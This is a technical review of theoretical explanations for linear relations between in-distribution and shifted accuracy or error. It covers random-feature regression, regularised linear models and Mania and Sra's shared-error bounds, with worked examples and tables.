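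No theorem could cover all nonlinear classifiers, even when the shift only changes the scale of the data. In 100,000 dimensions, the lengths of the input vectors vary by only about 0.2%, so if σ rises by 10%, nearly every shifted input is longer than any training input. A nonlinear classifier could give the same answers as a linear classifier with 90% ID accuracy, but reverse them for inputs longer than any in training. Its ID accuracy would still be 90%, but its shifted accuracy would be 12.2%, compared with 87.8% for the linear classifier. Extending the proof to deep networks would require showing that training on D doesn't produce such classifiers.

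## Random-feature regression under covariate shift

The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues applies to any linear classifier but barely covers how training finds one. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) instead analyze how training affects one nonlinear model. For models that differ only in size, they prove an exact linear relation between the errors on the original and shifted distributions. These are squared errors of real-valued predictions, so the result does not directly concern accuracy.

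### The model and the limit

Each input x is a list of d numbers with a normal distribution. Its mean is zero, and its covariance is Σ in training and Σ* at test. The label is

y = βᵀx/√d + ε

where β is a fixed list of weights, originally drawn at random, and ε is noise with variance σ². Only the inputs change between training and test, while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. This is called covariate shift.

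The learner is a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Each of the N features is a random weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Ridge regression on n examples fits only the last layer, minimising the squared training error plus a penalty on large weights. The test error is the average squared difference between the prediction and βᵀx/√d.

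At fixed sizes, this error depends on the random draws in a complicated way. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore let n, d and N grow together with fixed ratios. In that limit, nearly every draw gives the same error, and each nonlinear feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, which is called Gaussian equivalence. Random matrix theory can then reduce the large matrix inverse in the ridge solution to a single number, found by solving one equation. The formulas agree well with simulations at d = 512.

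The drawback is that the model can learn only linear functions in this limit, because a general quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, far too many to estimate from a number of examples proportional to d. Any nonlinear part of the target acts as extra noise.

### Plain linear regression first

The effect of the shift is easiest to see without random features. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and rᵢ that of the test inputs, so that rᵢ = λᵢ when there is no shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues call rᵢ the overlap coefficient.

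With more examples than dimensions and no ridge penalty, the estimated weights are correct on average. Their mean squared error along direction i is σ²/((n − d − 1)λᵢ), which is large when λᵢ is small because inputs that barely vary are a poor basis for estimating a weight. The test inputs multiply this error by rᵢ. Adding up the directions gives

test error = σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · avg(rᵢ/λᵢ)

where avg is the average over all d directions.

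Suppose a quarter of the directions have a training variance of 3 and the rest have 1/3. A first shift changes these variances to 0.4 and 1.2, and a second changes them to 3.86 and 0.05. The average variance is 1 in all three cases. The first shift multiplies the error by 2.73 because it moves variance into the directions where the estimate is poor. The second multiplies it by 0.43.

### From milder to harder shifts

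This suggests a way to order shifts without reference to any model. Tripuraneni and colleagues call shift A harder than shift B if the ratio of A's overlap coefficients to B's never increases as λᵢ increases, and A's average overlap is at least as large as B's. A shift is hard if it is harder than having no shift, and easy if having no shift is harder than it. In the example, the first shift is hard and the second is easy.

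For linear regression, a harder shift always gives a larger error. The same holds for random features if the shifts keep the average variance unchanged and the label noise is small enough. When the label noise is large, an easier shift can give a larger error than a harder one, because the noise in the fitted weights is then concentrated in the directions that the easier shift emphasises.

Many pairs of shifts cannot be ordered. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four training variances, 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and two shifts that assign the same four values to different directions. The ratios of the overlap coefficients are 1/6, 3, 5 and 2/5. Because these ratios rise and then fall, which shift causes the larger error depends on the network's width and activation function.

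### The line between two squared errors

The linear relation holds when there is no ridge penalty and the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more features than training examples (N > n). For a shift that keeps the average variance unchanged, we can rearrange their formula as

shifted error = F* + n/(N − n) · k · (ω + avg(rᵢqᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the share of the target's weight along direction i that the model fails to learn on average. With c = d/n, it is

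qᵢ = c/(c + κλᵢ), where κ solves κ · (ω + avg(λᵢqᵢ)) = 1

The number ω depends on the activation function and measures the noise-like part of the features relative to the linear part. For ReLU and an average input variance of 1, it is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The factor k is κ(σ² + avg(λᵢqᵢ)).

F* is the error that remains in an infinitely wide model:

F* = avg(rᵢqᵢ²) + S · avg((rᵢ/λᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)²)

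with S = c(σ² + avg(λᵢqᵢ²)) / (1 − c · avg((1 − qᵢ)²)). The first term comes from the part of the target that the model doesn't learn. The second comes from having a finite training sample, and it contains the same ratio rᵢ/λᵢ as linear regression.

Width affects the error only through n/(N − n), because κ, and therefore every qᵢ, is the same for all N > n. The in-distribution (ID) error follows the same formula with λᵢ in place of rᵢ. Call its infinite-width value F. Solving the ID formula for n/(N − n) and substituting the result into the shifted one gives

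shifted error = F* − slope · F + slope · ID error

slope = (ω + avg(rᵢqᵢ)) / (ω + avg(λᵢqᵢ))

The line ends at the point (F, F*), and wider models lie closer to it. If the shift changes the average variance, the slope's numerator uses the value of ω for the new variance. The slope is also multiplied by a second constant, which depends on the activation function and equals 1 for ReLU. F* changes accordingly.

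The next table applies these formulas to the two shifts above, with d/n = 0.5, σ² = 0.01 and ReLU features. The model fails to learn 8% of the target's weight along the high-variance directions and 45% along the others. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Width N | n/(N − n) | ID error | Error, hard shift | Error, easy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5n | 2 | 0.439 | 0.743 | 0.339 |
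| 2n | 1 | 0.256 | 0.479 | 0.183 |
| 5n | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.065 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.073 | 0.215 | 0.026 |

The slope is 1.441 for the hard shift and 0.855 for the easy one, with intercepts of 0.110 and −0.036. A hard shift that preserves the average variance always has a slope of at least 1, because it moves variance into directions with a larger qᵢ. Wider models therefore lose less under such a shift. An easy shift has a slope of at most 1. Shifts that are neither hard nor easy still produce an exact line, because the derivation does not use the order.

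The slope doesn't depend on the labels, so we could estimate it from unlabelled inputs, given the activation function and d/n. This makes the theory more specific than the difficulty model, where we have to fit the slope. To estimate the intercept, we would also need the noise variance σ².

### Where the relation bends

Tripuraneni and colleagues plot this same hard shift across all widths. With a small ridge penalty (0.005), the curve is nearly straight for N > n but clearly bent for N < n, and the bend remains when they remove the penalty. For N > n, the penalty's effect is too small to see on the main plot, so they plot the deviations from a straight line separately. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, prove an upper bound on these deviations that vanishes as the penalty goes to zero. For a fixed small penalty, the guarantee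 is weakest when N is close to n.

The relation fails for N < n because κ then depends on the width, so wider models learn a different share of each direction. Still without a penalty, the formula for this regime gives an ID error of 0.80 and a shifted error of 1.18 at N = 0.1n, and errors of 0.62 and 1.12 at N = 0.5n. A model with no features predicts zero and has an error of 1 on both distributions, so the first few features lower the ID error but raise the shifted one. These features mostly help with the high-variance training directions. After the shift, most of the features' variation comes from other directions, so the predictions add more error than they remove.

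The exact result holds only for models that fit every training label, so it does not cover many of the models on the observed lines, such as the partly trained networks of Miller and colleagues.

The theorem also gives a separate line for each training-set size and activation function. Doubling n in the example changes the hard-shift line from 0.110 + 1.44 × ID error to 0.041 + 1.31 × ID error. At an ID error of 0.20, the shifted error is then 0.30 instead of 0.40. On the image datasets, however, models trained on different amounts of data fall on the same line.

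### From squared error to accuracy

Squared error and accuracy can respond differently to the same shift. Suppose we use the sign of the prediction to guess the sign of βᵀx. If a shift doubles the variance of every input, both the target and the output of a ReLU random-feature model grow by a factor of √2. The squared error doubles, but the signs don't change, so the accuracy stays the same.

To translate the theorem into accuracies, we need the correlation between prediction and target. If the two are jointly normal with correlation R, they have the same sign with probability

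accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

This is a form of Grothendieck's identity, which *Task Shift* (2025) uses in its analysis of linear models. Joint normality is an extra assumption here, though a plausible one in the high-dimensional limit. In the example the target has variance 1, and its covariance with the prediction is C = avg(rᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), which doesn't depend on width. The variance of the prediction is the squared error minus 1 plus 2C, so

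R = C / √(error − 1 + 2C)

The next table converts the errors for the hard shift. The slopes are measured from the row above.

| Width N | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw slope | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5n | 79.0% | 71.1% | | |
| 2n | 83.4% | 75.9% | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| 5n | 89.0% | 83.5% | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| No limit | 92.2% | 88.7% | 1.65 | 1.25 |

The exact linear relationship between squared errors becomes a curve when plotted as accuracies. The curve is straighter on probit axes than on raw ones. A probit line through the first and last rows misses the two middle rows by only about 0.8 percentage points, a gap that would be hard to detect with a few thousand test images. The model can therefore nearly reproduce the observed pattern, but it doesn't explain why the probit would be the right scale, and another shift could bend the curve more.

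Tripuraneni and colleagues support their account by comparing it with ImageNet classifiers. As predicted, the slope of raw accuracy is above 1 on a set of greyscale images, which are harder, and below 1 on a set of photographs that annotators agreed on, which are easier. But this is weak evidence for random features in particular, because the difficulty model predicts the same raw slopes for fairly accurate classifiers when every example becomes equally harder or easier. The ImageNet classifiers also differ in much more than width.

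Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test by training random-feature models on real images, with 1,000 training examples, no ridge penalty and 3,000 to 49,000 features. They used two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, a reduced version of ImageNet, and Camelyon17. The shifted data were corrupted images for the first two and images from another hospital for the third. The squared errors showed no clear linear trend, especially on the reduced ImageNet and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, which the theorem assumes is fixed. Even corrupting a photograph can change this rule, because it can alter how pixel values relate to the class without altering what the photograph shows. The theorem's central assumption therefore probably fails on some of the shifts people test.

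### Later exact results

In 2021, Tripuraneni and colleagues left models with trained features and losses other than squared error, such as logistic loss, to future work. Several later papers keep squared error but extend the exact theory in other directions. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives formulas for random-feature regression under covariate shift when gradient descent stops before it converges, in the limit of very small steps. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) allows the training examples to depend on one another. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) covers changes in both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels, and doesn't assume that the true relation is linear. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) argues that, for random-feature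 models, changes in this relation matter at least as much as covariate shift.

Other work examines when the asymptotic formulas are accurate. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) bounds their error at finite sizes, but without covariate shift. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features with quadratic scaling, where replacing nonlinear features with linear ones plus noise can fail.

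*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) approximates a trained network's first-layer weights by a Gaussian distribution that favours certain directions. It shows that this is equivalent to keeping random weights that favour no direction and changing the input distribution. Formulas for random features might therefore apply to a trained network with adjusted covariances. But the adjustment depends on what the network learned, so two networks trained differently would have different adjusted covariances, and the theorem would not imply that they fall on the same line.

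## Regularised linear models: linear or only monotone relations

The exact line in random-feature regression connects models that differ only in width. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel keep the features fixed and vary the amount of training data, the strength of regularisation, the training loss and the labels. The ID and shifted errors then follow a straight line, follow a rising curve or have no fixed relation, depending on the shift and on how we measure error.

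### Inputs that move to another subspace

Their simplest case is linear regression with unlimited training data. The label is βᵀx plus noise, and the true weights β stay the same under the shift. The training inputs lie in a subspace S of the feature space, and the shifted inputs in another subspace S′. Each set of inputs has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction of its subspace.

Ridge regression chooses weights β̂ that minimise the average squared error plus λ‖β̂‖². Write β = β_in + β_out, where β_in lies in S and β_out is perpendicular to it. The training inputs contain no information about β_out, so the penalty sets that part of β̂ to zero. Along each direction i inside S, ridge regression minimises (β̂ᵢ − βᵢ)² + λβ̂ᵢ², which gives β̂ᵢ = βᵢ/(1 + λ). The solution is therefore

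β̂ = aβ_in, with a = 1/(1 + λ)

Suppose first that β lies entirely in S. The learned weights then differ from the true ones by (1 − a)β, and only the part of this difference that lies in a test set's subspace affects predictions there. Let Π′ be the projection onto S′, and let σ² and σ′² be the variances of the label noise. Then

ID error = (1 − a)²‖β‖² + σ²

shifted error = (1 − a)²‖Π′β‖² + σ′²

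Solving the first equation for (1 − a)² and substituting into the second gives

shifted error = σ′² + s · (ID error − σ²), with s = ‖Π′β‖²/‖β‖²

Changing λ moves the model along this line. The slope is the share of β's squared length that lies in S′, so it is at most 1. For example, if β = (1, 2, 0), the training inputs vary only in the first two features, and the shifted inputs vary only in the last two, then the slope is 4/5. With both noise variances at 0.1, λ = 1 gives an ID error of 1.35 and a shifted error of 1.10.

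If β has a part outside S, the learned weights differ from the true ones by (1 − a)β_in + β_out. The ID error keeps its form, with β_in in place of β, but the shifted error becomes

(1 − a)²‖Π′β_in‖² + 2(1 − a) · β_inᵀΠ′β_out + ‖Π′β_out‖² + σ′²

The middle term is proportional to 1 − a rather than (1 − a)², so it makes the relation nonlinear unless it vanishes. LeJeune and colleagues prove that the relation is linear if and only if β_inᵀΠ′β_out is zero. This product is zero whenever one subspace contains the other. If S contains S′, then β_out is perpendicular to S′ and Π′β_out is zero. If S′ contains S, then Π′ leaves β_in unchanged, and β_in is perpendicular to β_out.

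The middle term can reverse the trend. Suppose there are two features and no label noise, only the first feature varies in training, and the two features are always equal in the shifted data. If β = (1, −1), the ID error is (1 − a)² and the shifted error is a²/2. Weakening the penalty lowers the ID error from 1 to 0 but raises the shifted error from 0 to 0.5, because the two features cancel in every shifted label and the model has learned only one of them. If β = (1, 1), the shifted error is (2 − a)²/2, which falls from 2 to 0.5 as the ID error falls, but not linearly.

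The average of these two shifted errors is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a)², which is linear in the ID error. The middle term also averages to zero for any two subspaces if β is random and its coordinates are uncorrelated with an average square of 1, so the average errors lie exactly on a line. A real task has only one β, but in many dimensions the middle term is a sum of many small contributions with different signs, so it is usually small for a single β too.

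### Why two numbers describe every trained model

The general result covers finite training sets, and it applies to both regression and classification. Inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and the shift changes their covariance from Σ to Σ′. For each input x, let t = βᵀx be the true score and m = β̂ᵀx the model's score. In regression, m is an estimate of t. In two-class classification, the model is right when m and t have the same sign.

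Both scores are weighted sums of the same normal variables, so they are jointly normal with mean zero. Their joint distribution depends only on their 2×2 covariance matrix, which contains the variance of t, the variance of m and their covariance. The two errors therefore depend on only six numbers, three for each distribution, however many features there are.

So far, nothing connects the two matrices. For that, LeJeune and colleagues need to know what weights training produces. They consider any model that minimises a convex loss plus a ridge penalty, subject to technical conditions on the loss. They then use a result of Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, for the limit in which the number of examples and the number of features grow in proportion. If the training inputs have variance 1 in every direction of S and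 none outside it, the trained weights behave like

β̂ = aβ_in + bg

where g is a vector of independent standard normal noise in S, unrelated to β. Training recovers the learnable part of the true weights, multiplied by a, and adds noise of the same size in every direction. The sample size, penalty, loss and labels affect the errors only through a and b. In the case with unlimited data, b was zero.

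Scale the weights so that the coordinates of β have variance 1, and let r be the share of the feature dimensions that belong to S. Leaving out label noise,

ID squared error = r · ((1 − a)² + b²)

For classification, the correlation between t and m is a/√(a² + b²). By the identity used for random features, the misclassification error E is the angle with this cosine, divided by π. The tangent of that angle is b/a, so for positive a

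tan(πE) = b/a

Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes a and b but not the sign of any prediction. Misclassification therefore depends only on the ratio b/a, while squared error depends on both a and b.

### Squared error needs a shift unrelated to the task

Three numbers, γ, κ and μ, describe the shift. These letters have new meanings here. The shift multiplies the variance of β_inᵀx, the learnable part of the true score, by γ. It multiplies the variance of the noise gᵀx by κ, which equals the average variance of the shifted inputs over the directions of S. The third number, μ, is the total variance of the true score under the shift divided by the variance of its learnable part. It is above 1 if the shifted labels depend on directions that were missing from training.

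If the changes in variance are unrelated to β, then γ = κ. Suppose instead that the squared true weight is 1.8 in half of the directions in S and 0.2 in the other half. A shift that changes the input variance to 0.5 in the first half and 1.5 in the second leaves κ at 1 but lowers γ to 0.6, because it puts more of the variance in directions with small true weights, which the model learns badly relative to the noise. Swapping the two variances gives γ = 1.4.

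Assuming that Σ and Σ′ have the same eigenvectors, the shifted squared error is

r · (γ(1 − a)² + κb² + γ(μ − 1))

The shift multiplies the error from wrongly scaled weights by γ and the error from noisy weights by κ. Consider two models with an ID error of 0.25 and r = μ = 1. One has a = 0.5 and no noise, and the other has a = 1 and b = 0.5. Under the shift with γ = 0.6 and κ = 1, their errors become 0.15 and 0.25, so ID error doesn't determine shifted error. If γ = κ, however,

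shifted error = γ · ID error + γr(μ − 1)

This is the regression half of their main result, Theorem 3, which also states that no monotone relation holds across all these models unless γ = κ. In a plot of b² against (1 − a)², models with equal ID error lie on a straight line, and so do models with equal shifted error. Shifted error is a function of ID error only if the two sets of lines coincide, which requires γ = κ. Any monotone relation between the squared errors is therefore linear.

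In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 800 features, LeJeune and colleagues set γ = κ = 1.56 and μ = 1.14. Ridge models with different penalties stayed close to the predicted line, including those with penalties beyond the best value. Individual models could still depart locally from a monotone relation, because the result is exact only in the limit.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that the best penalty λ under a shift can be negative, even when the training inputs have equal variance in every direction. Whenever the best penalties for the two distributions differ, some change in λ lowers one error and raises the other, so the relation between the errors is not increasing.

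### Misclassification follows a curve

The classification half of Theorem 3 does not need γ = κ. The covariance of the two scores under the shift is raγ, and their variances are rγμ for t and r(a²γ + b²κ) for m. Calculating the correlation and replacing b/a with tan(πE) gives the shifted misclassification error E′:

1/cos²(πE′) = μ · (1 + (κ/γ) · tan²(πE))

E′ rises with E for any values of the three shift parameters, so a classifier that is more accurate in distribution is also more accurate under shift. In a second simulation, with μ = 1.14 and κ = 5γ, ridge and logistic regression trained on labels that were 20% wrong followed nearly the same curve as ridge regression trained on exact scores. The formula gives a shifted error of 22.7% for a classifier with 10% ID error. It gives 11.5% even for a classifier with no ID error, because the shifted labels depend on directions that no classifier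 could learn about in training.

The relation becomes linear after a transformation if μ = 1:

ln tan(πE′) = ln tan(πE) + ½ ln(κ/γ)

LeJeune and colleagues call this transformation "strikingly similar" to the probit. They support this with the inequality

|½Φ(u/√2) − arctan(eᵘ)/π| ≤ 0.01 for all u

Setting u = ln tan(πE) turns the second term into E. The inequality therefore compares u with √2 times the probit of 2E, where E is the error. The published plots use the probit of the accuracy, which is minus the probit of E. Using 2E instead of E moves the centre of the scale from 50% accuracy to 75%, and the two scales differ most for weak classifiers. The next table applies the formula with μ = 1 and κ/γ = 4.

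| ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ordinary probit slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% | |
| 70% | 61.1% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 69.2% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 81.7% | 0.91 |
| 95% | 90.2% | 1.08 |
| 98% | 96.0% | 1.12 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.11 |

On the log-tangent scale, these points lie on a line with slope 1. On ordinary probit axes, a line through the first and last rows misses the third by about six percentage points. At accuracies of 80% and above, a probit line fits to within 1.5 percentage points, so the two scales would be hard to tell apart using only accurate classifiers. A two-class task with many weak classifiers could make the difference visible, but the points for Camelyon17, which has two classes, are too scattered to help.

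The log-tangent line also has no adjustable slope, whereas in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues the slope depends on the shift. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) derives another exact probit line for linear classifiers with two classes. The probit of a classifier's accuracy on a test distribution is √n/(ξ√d) times a factor specific to that distribution, where n is the number of training examples and ξ represents variation due to the training algorithm. Both n and ξ cancel in the ratio of two such probits, just as b/a drops out of the relation above. The scale that makes the relation linear thus depends on how the labels arise. It is the probit when the classes are overlapping Gaussians and the tangent when the label is the sign of a linear score.

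LeJeune and colleagues suggest, based on the resemblance to the probit, that reproduced test sets such as those of Recht and colleagues may have μ close to 1 and γ different from κ. This inference is weak because the theorem covers only two classes, while the reproduced test sets have ten or a thousand, and because Mania and Sra showed that even two joined straight segments fit the ImageNet accuracies almost as well as a probit line.

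The theorem also depends on the error measure and the penalty. A model can be trained with logistic or hinge loss, but if we plot the average loss on each test set instead of the share of mistakes, the relation need not be monotone, because both losses depend on the size of m as well as its sign. In a simulation with γ = κ = 1 and μ = 1.2, changing a alone made the relation non-monotone for both losses but not for misclassification. LeJeune and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models by validation accuracy, not validation loss. With an ℓ1 penalty, the noise in a weight depends on the size of the true weight, and they can guarantee a monotone relation only when γ = κ.

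### The object-detection test

Earlier tests on tasks with real-valued outputs, such as pose estimation, had scored each output as right or wrong. To test squared error directly, LeJeune and colleagues used 13 object detectors from six families, all trained on COCO 2017, a collection of labelled photographs. They measured the mean squared error in the coordinates of the boxes the detectors drew around people, both on COCO's validation images and on VOC 2012, another photograph collection. Every detector did worse on VOC, and the detectors' errors on the two datasets were approximately linearly related.

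They then checked whether the inputs to the last layer behave like the subspace model. One detector, YOLOv5, produces 512 features for each detected person. The 100 directions of greatest variance account for 96.0% of the variance on COCO and 95.6% on VOC, so the features on each dataset lie close to a 100-dimensional subspace. The similarity of the two subspaces, defined as the square root of the average squared cosine of the angles between them, is 0.855. It would be 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.44 for two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space.

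The theorem requires one subspace to contain the other, which for subspaces of equal dimension means a similarity of exactly 1. The similarity of 0.855, which LeJeune and colleagues regard as a reason to expect a line, leaves about 27% of the average squared length outside the other subspace. High similarity doesn't rule out a bend either, since the two-feature example with a reversed trend has a similarity of 0.71. The argument from random weights is probably a better explanation, because it doesn't require containment and 100 dimensions give the middle term many chances to cancel. The features also vary more on VOC than on COCO, which the first theorem excludes but γ can represent.

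### Are there two separate mechanisms?

LeJeune and colleagues conclude that the lines observed in regression and classification have "independent mechanisms", namely a change of subspace for regression and a change in feature scaling for classification. Theorem 3 gives some support for this. If μ = 1 and γ = κ, a classifier's error doesn't change under the shift. A log-tangent line away from the diagonal therefore requires γ ≠ κ, which rules out a general relation between squared errors. With γ = κ and μ > 1, squared errors follow an exact line, while misclassification error levels off above zero.

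However, both results come from the same reduction of the trained weights to a and b. The two error measures differ in which shifts preserve a linear relation, and regression doesn't need a new subspace for the relation to be linear. If a shift doubles the variance of every input, then γ = κ = 2 and μ = 1, and squared errors lie on a line with slope 2. γ = κ is necessary only if a and b can vary separately. If models differ in a single respect, their errors can lie on a line even when γ ≠ κ, as Tripuraneni and colleagues found for width.

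The experiments don't settle the question, since none of them measures both errors for the same models under the same shift. This comparison would be difficult on real classification data, because the theorem is about squared error against the true score t, and class labels give only the sign of t.

### One feature space at a time

The simple form of Theorem 3 assumes equal training variance in every direction of S. Without this assumption, a third number, h, is needed to describe the trained weights. Ridge regularisation multiplies the weight along a direction of variance v by v/(v + h), so it shrinks the weights along low-variance directions most. The relation is then monotone only if the shift meets further conditions for every value of h. As in the Gaussian model, multiplying the whole covariance by a constant meets these conditions, but adding equal noise to features of unequal variance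 generally doesn't.

A more serious limit is that γ, κ and μ belong to one set of features, while each neural network learns its own. LeJeune and colleagues illustrate this with seven networks trained to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested on ARDIS, digits from Swedish church records. They recorded both accuracies at several stages of training and fitted the theoretical curve to each network. The curves differed between networks and fitted all of them well except ResNet50. This is a lenient test, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to about six points. Several networks lost accuracy on ARDIS when they reached about 90% on MNIST. LeJeune and colleagues attribute this drop to features that change during training.

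The theory can therefore explain why more data or a different penalty moves a model along a curve, but not why nearest neighbours, kernel machines and deep networks share one line on CIFAR-10.2. Sharing a line would require the shift to have nearly the same κ/γ and μ in all their feature spaces, and nothing in the theory makes this likely.

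## Shared errors as a reason for the trend

Mania and Sra describe each model only by which examples it gets right, without reference to features. This lets them compare a nearest-neighbour classifier directly with a deep network, and they assume nothing about how the inputs are distributed. Their argument places one condition on how much the models' errors overlap and another on how much the shift changes the frequency of examples on which the models differ.

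### The two conditions

For two models, the dominance probability is the probability that the less accurate model is right and the more accurate one is wrong on an example drawn from the original distribution D. For example, if model A has 70% ID accuracy, model B has 80%, and A is right while B is wrong on 3% of all examples, the dominance probability is 0.03. B is then right while A is wrong on 13%. Mania and Sra call a set of models ordered if every pair has a dominance probability of zero. In an ordered set, a more accurate model is right on every example that a less accurate one gets right.

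The second condition compares D with the shifted distribution D′. Any three models produce eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers on an example, such as "models 1 and 2 right, model 3 wrong". Let p be the probability of a pattern under D and q its probability under D′. The distributions are close if

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

for every choice of three models and for six of the eight patterns. The numbers δ₁ and δ₂ limit the relative change in a pattern's probability, and ν₁ and ν₂ allow a small absolute change on top of that. On a plot of q against p, the condition confines the patterns to a wedge.

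The condition leaves out the patterns "all three right" and "all three wrong", because changes in their probabilities raise or lower all three shifted accuracies equally. If the shift replaces 10% of the examples, all of which the three models got right, with examples that all three get wrong, every model loses ten points and the probabilities of the other six patterns stay the same. The condition can therefore hold even when the two distributions are far apart in total variation and accuracy falls a long way. This is the main difference from the classical bounds, which limit the drop in accuracy.

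### Why neither condition is enough

Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and are ordered so that each gets right every example that a weaker one does. This ordering does not determine how often D′ produces the examples that separate them. Under D, 10% of examples are ones that only models 2 and 3 get right, and another 10% are ones that only model 3 gets right. If the shift changes these shares to 0% and 30%, and lowers the share that all three get right from 60% to 40%, the shifted accuracies are 40%, 40% and 70%. Model 2 is then 15 points below the line through the other two.

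Closeness alone also doesn't guarantee a linear trend. Suppose two models each have 60% ID accuracy. Both are right on 20% of examples, and each is right alone on another 40%. The shift makes the examples that only the first model gets right 20% more common, and those that only the second gets right 20% less common, so their shares become 48% and 32%. The models' accuracies are then 68% and 52%. Because their ID accuracies are equal, any line that predicts shifted accuracy from ID accuracy misses at least one of them by eight points or more. Yet no pattern's probability changed by more than a fifth, so the condition holds with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.2 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0. The condition still holds if a third model is added, provided that model's accuracy within each group of examples doesn't change.

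The dominance probability of 0.40 causes the problem in the second example. If the closeness were the same but the models were ordered, the bound derived next would guarantee that, among three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one lies within two points of the line.

### The bound for three ordered models

Let the ID accuracies be a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ and the shifted accuracies a₁′, a₂′ and a₃′. Subscripts on p and q list the models that are right, so p₂₃ is the probability under D that models 2 and 3 are right and model 1 is wrong. Because the models are ordered, the patterns 1, 2, 12 and 13 have probability zero under D. Therefore

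a₁ = p₁₂₃, a₂ = p₁₂₃ + p₂₃, a₃ = p₁₂₃ + p₂₃ + p₃

The gap between the first two accuracies is g = p₂₃, and the gap between the last two is h = p₃.

Now draw the line through the points for models 1 and 3. At a₂, its height is the weighted average wa₃′ + (1 − w)a₁′, where w = g/(g + h). Subtracting a₂′ gives the middle model's residual, apart from its sign. If we write each shifted accuracy as a sum of pattern probabilities, q₁₂₃ cancels and

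residual = [wq₃ − (1 − w)q₂₃] + [q₁₃ + (1 − w)q₁ − wq₁₂ − q₂]

The first bracket would be zero if q₃ and q₂₃ were the same multiple of p₃ and p₂₃. It is largest when the shift raises one as much as the condition allows and lowers the other as much as possible. Substituting those limits gives at most

(δ₁ + δ₂) · gh/(g + h) + max(ν₁, ν₂)

The second bracket contains only patterns that never occur under D, so each of these q's is at most ν₂. Two of them have a plus sign and two a minus sign. The bracket is therefore largest in size when one such pair is at its limit and the other is zero, which gives at most (1 + max(g, h)/(g + h)) · ν₂. Adding the two parts gives

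|residual| ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) · gh/(g + h) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(g, h)/(g + h)) · ν₂

This is Proposition 1 of Mania and Sra. In the simpler case where ν₁ and ν₂ are zero, the slope from model 1 to model 2 is q₂₃/p₂₃, and the slope from model 2 to model 3 is q₃/p₃. Closeness keeps both slopes between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so the path through the three points can't bend sharply.

For ImageNet and its reproduced test set, ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra found values of δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, both gaps are 0.1, and the bound is

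0.69 × 0.05 + 0.008 + 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.0545

or about 5.5 percentage points. The last two terms contribute 2 points and don't shrink as the models get closer in accuracy. For models at 74%, 75% and 76%, the bound is still about 2.3 points, more than the gaps themselves, so it doesn't even guarantee that the three keep their ranking.

### From three models to a whole set

A scatter plot is nearly straight if every three points on it are. To make this precise, draw the line from the least accurate model to the most accurate one, and find the points farthest above and below it. Two parallel lines through those points enclose the whole plot, and a line halfway between them is the one to use. Applying the three-model bound to the two extreme points, then maximising over their possible positions, shows that some line has residuals of at most

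(25/64) · (highest − lowest ID accuracy) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

The ImageNet models have ID accuracies from 21% to 83%. With the same four values as before, the guarantee is

0.391 × 0.62 × 0.345 + 3 × 0.008 ≈ 0.108

or about 11 percentage points on either side of the line. The largest residual from the fitted raw line is only 4.4 points. A margin of 11 points is about as large as the drops in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which run from 11 to 14 points. The corollary thus leaves room for far more scatter and curvature than anyone has observed. Mania and Sra mention that a longer proof would improve the constant 25/64, but most of the looseness probably comes from elsewhere. The values of δ and ν have to cover the worst pattern for any three models, and the proof then assumes that the worst changes coincide.

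### Measurements on ImageNet

The 66 ImageNet models form 45,760 groups of three, each with six patterns. Mania and Sra estimated the probability of each of the resulting 274,560 patterns on both test sets. All of them fall inside the wedge given above, and 95% fall inside a much smaller wedge with δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005. Because δ₁ is zero in the smaller wedge, examples that separate the models are rarely much less common in ImageNet-V2 than in ImageNet, and they are often more common, which fits a raw slope above 1.

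The smaller wedge would lower the corollary's guarantee to about 4.5 points, close to the observed 4.4. The 4.5 figure isn't guaranteed, because 5% of the patterns fall outside the wedge, but it suggests that a few unusual patterns cause much of the looseness.

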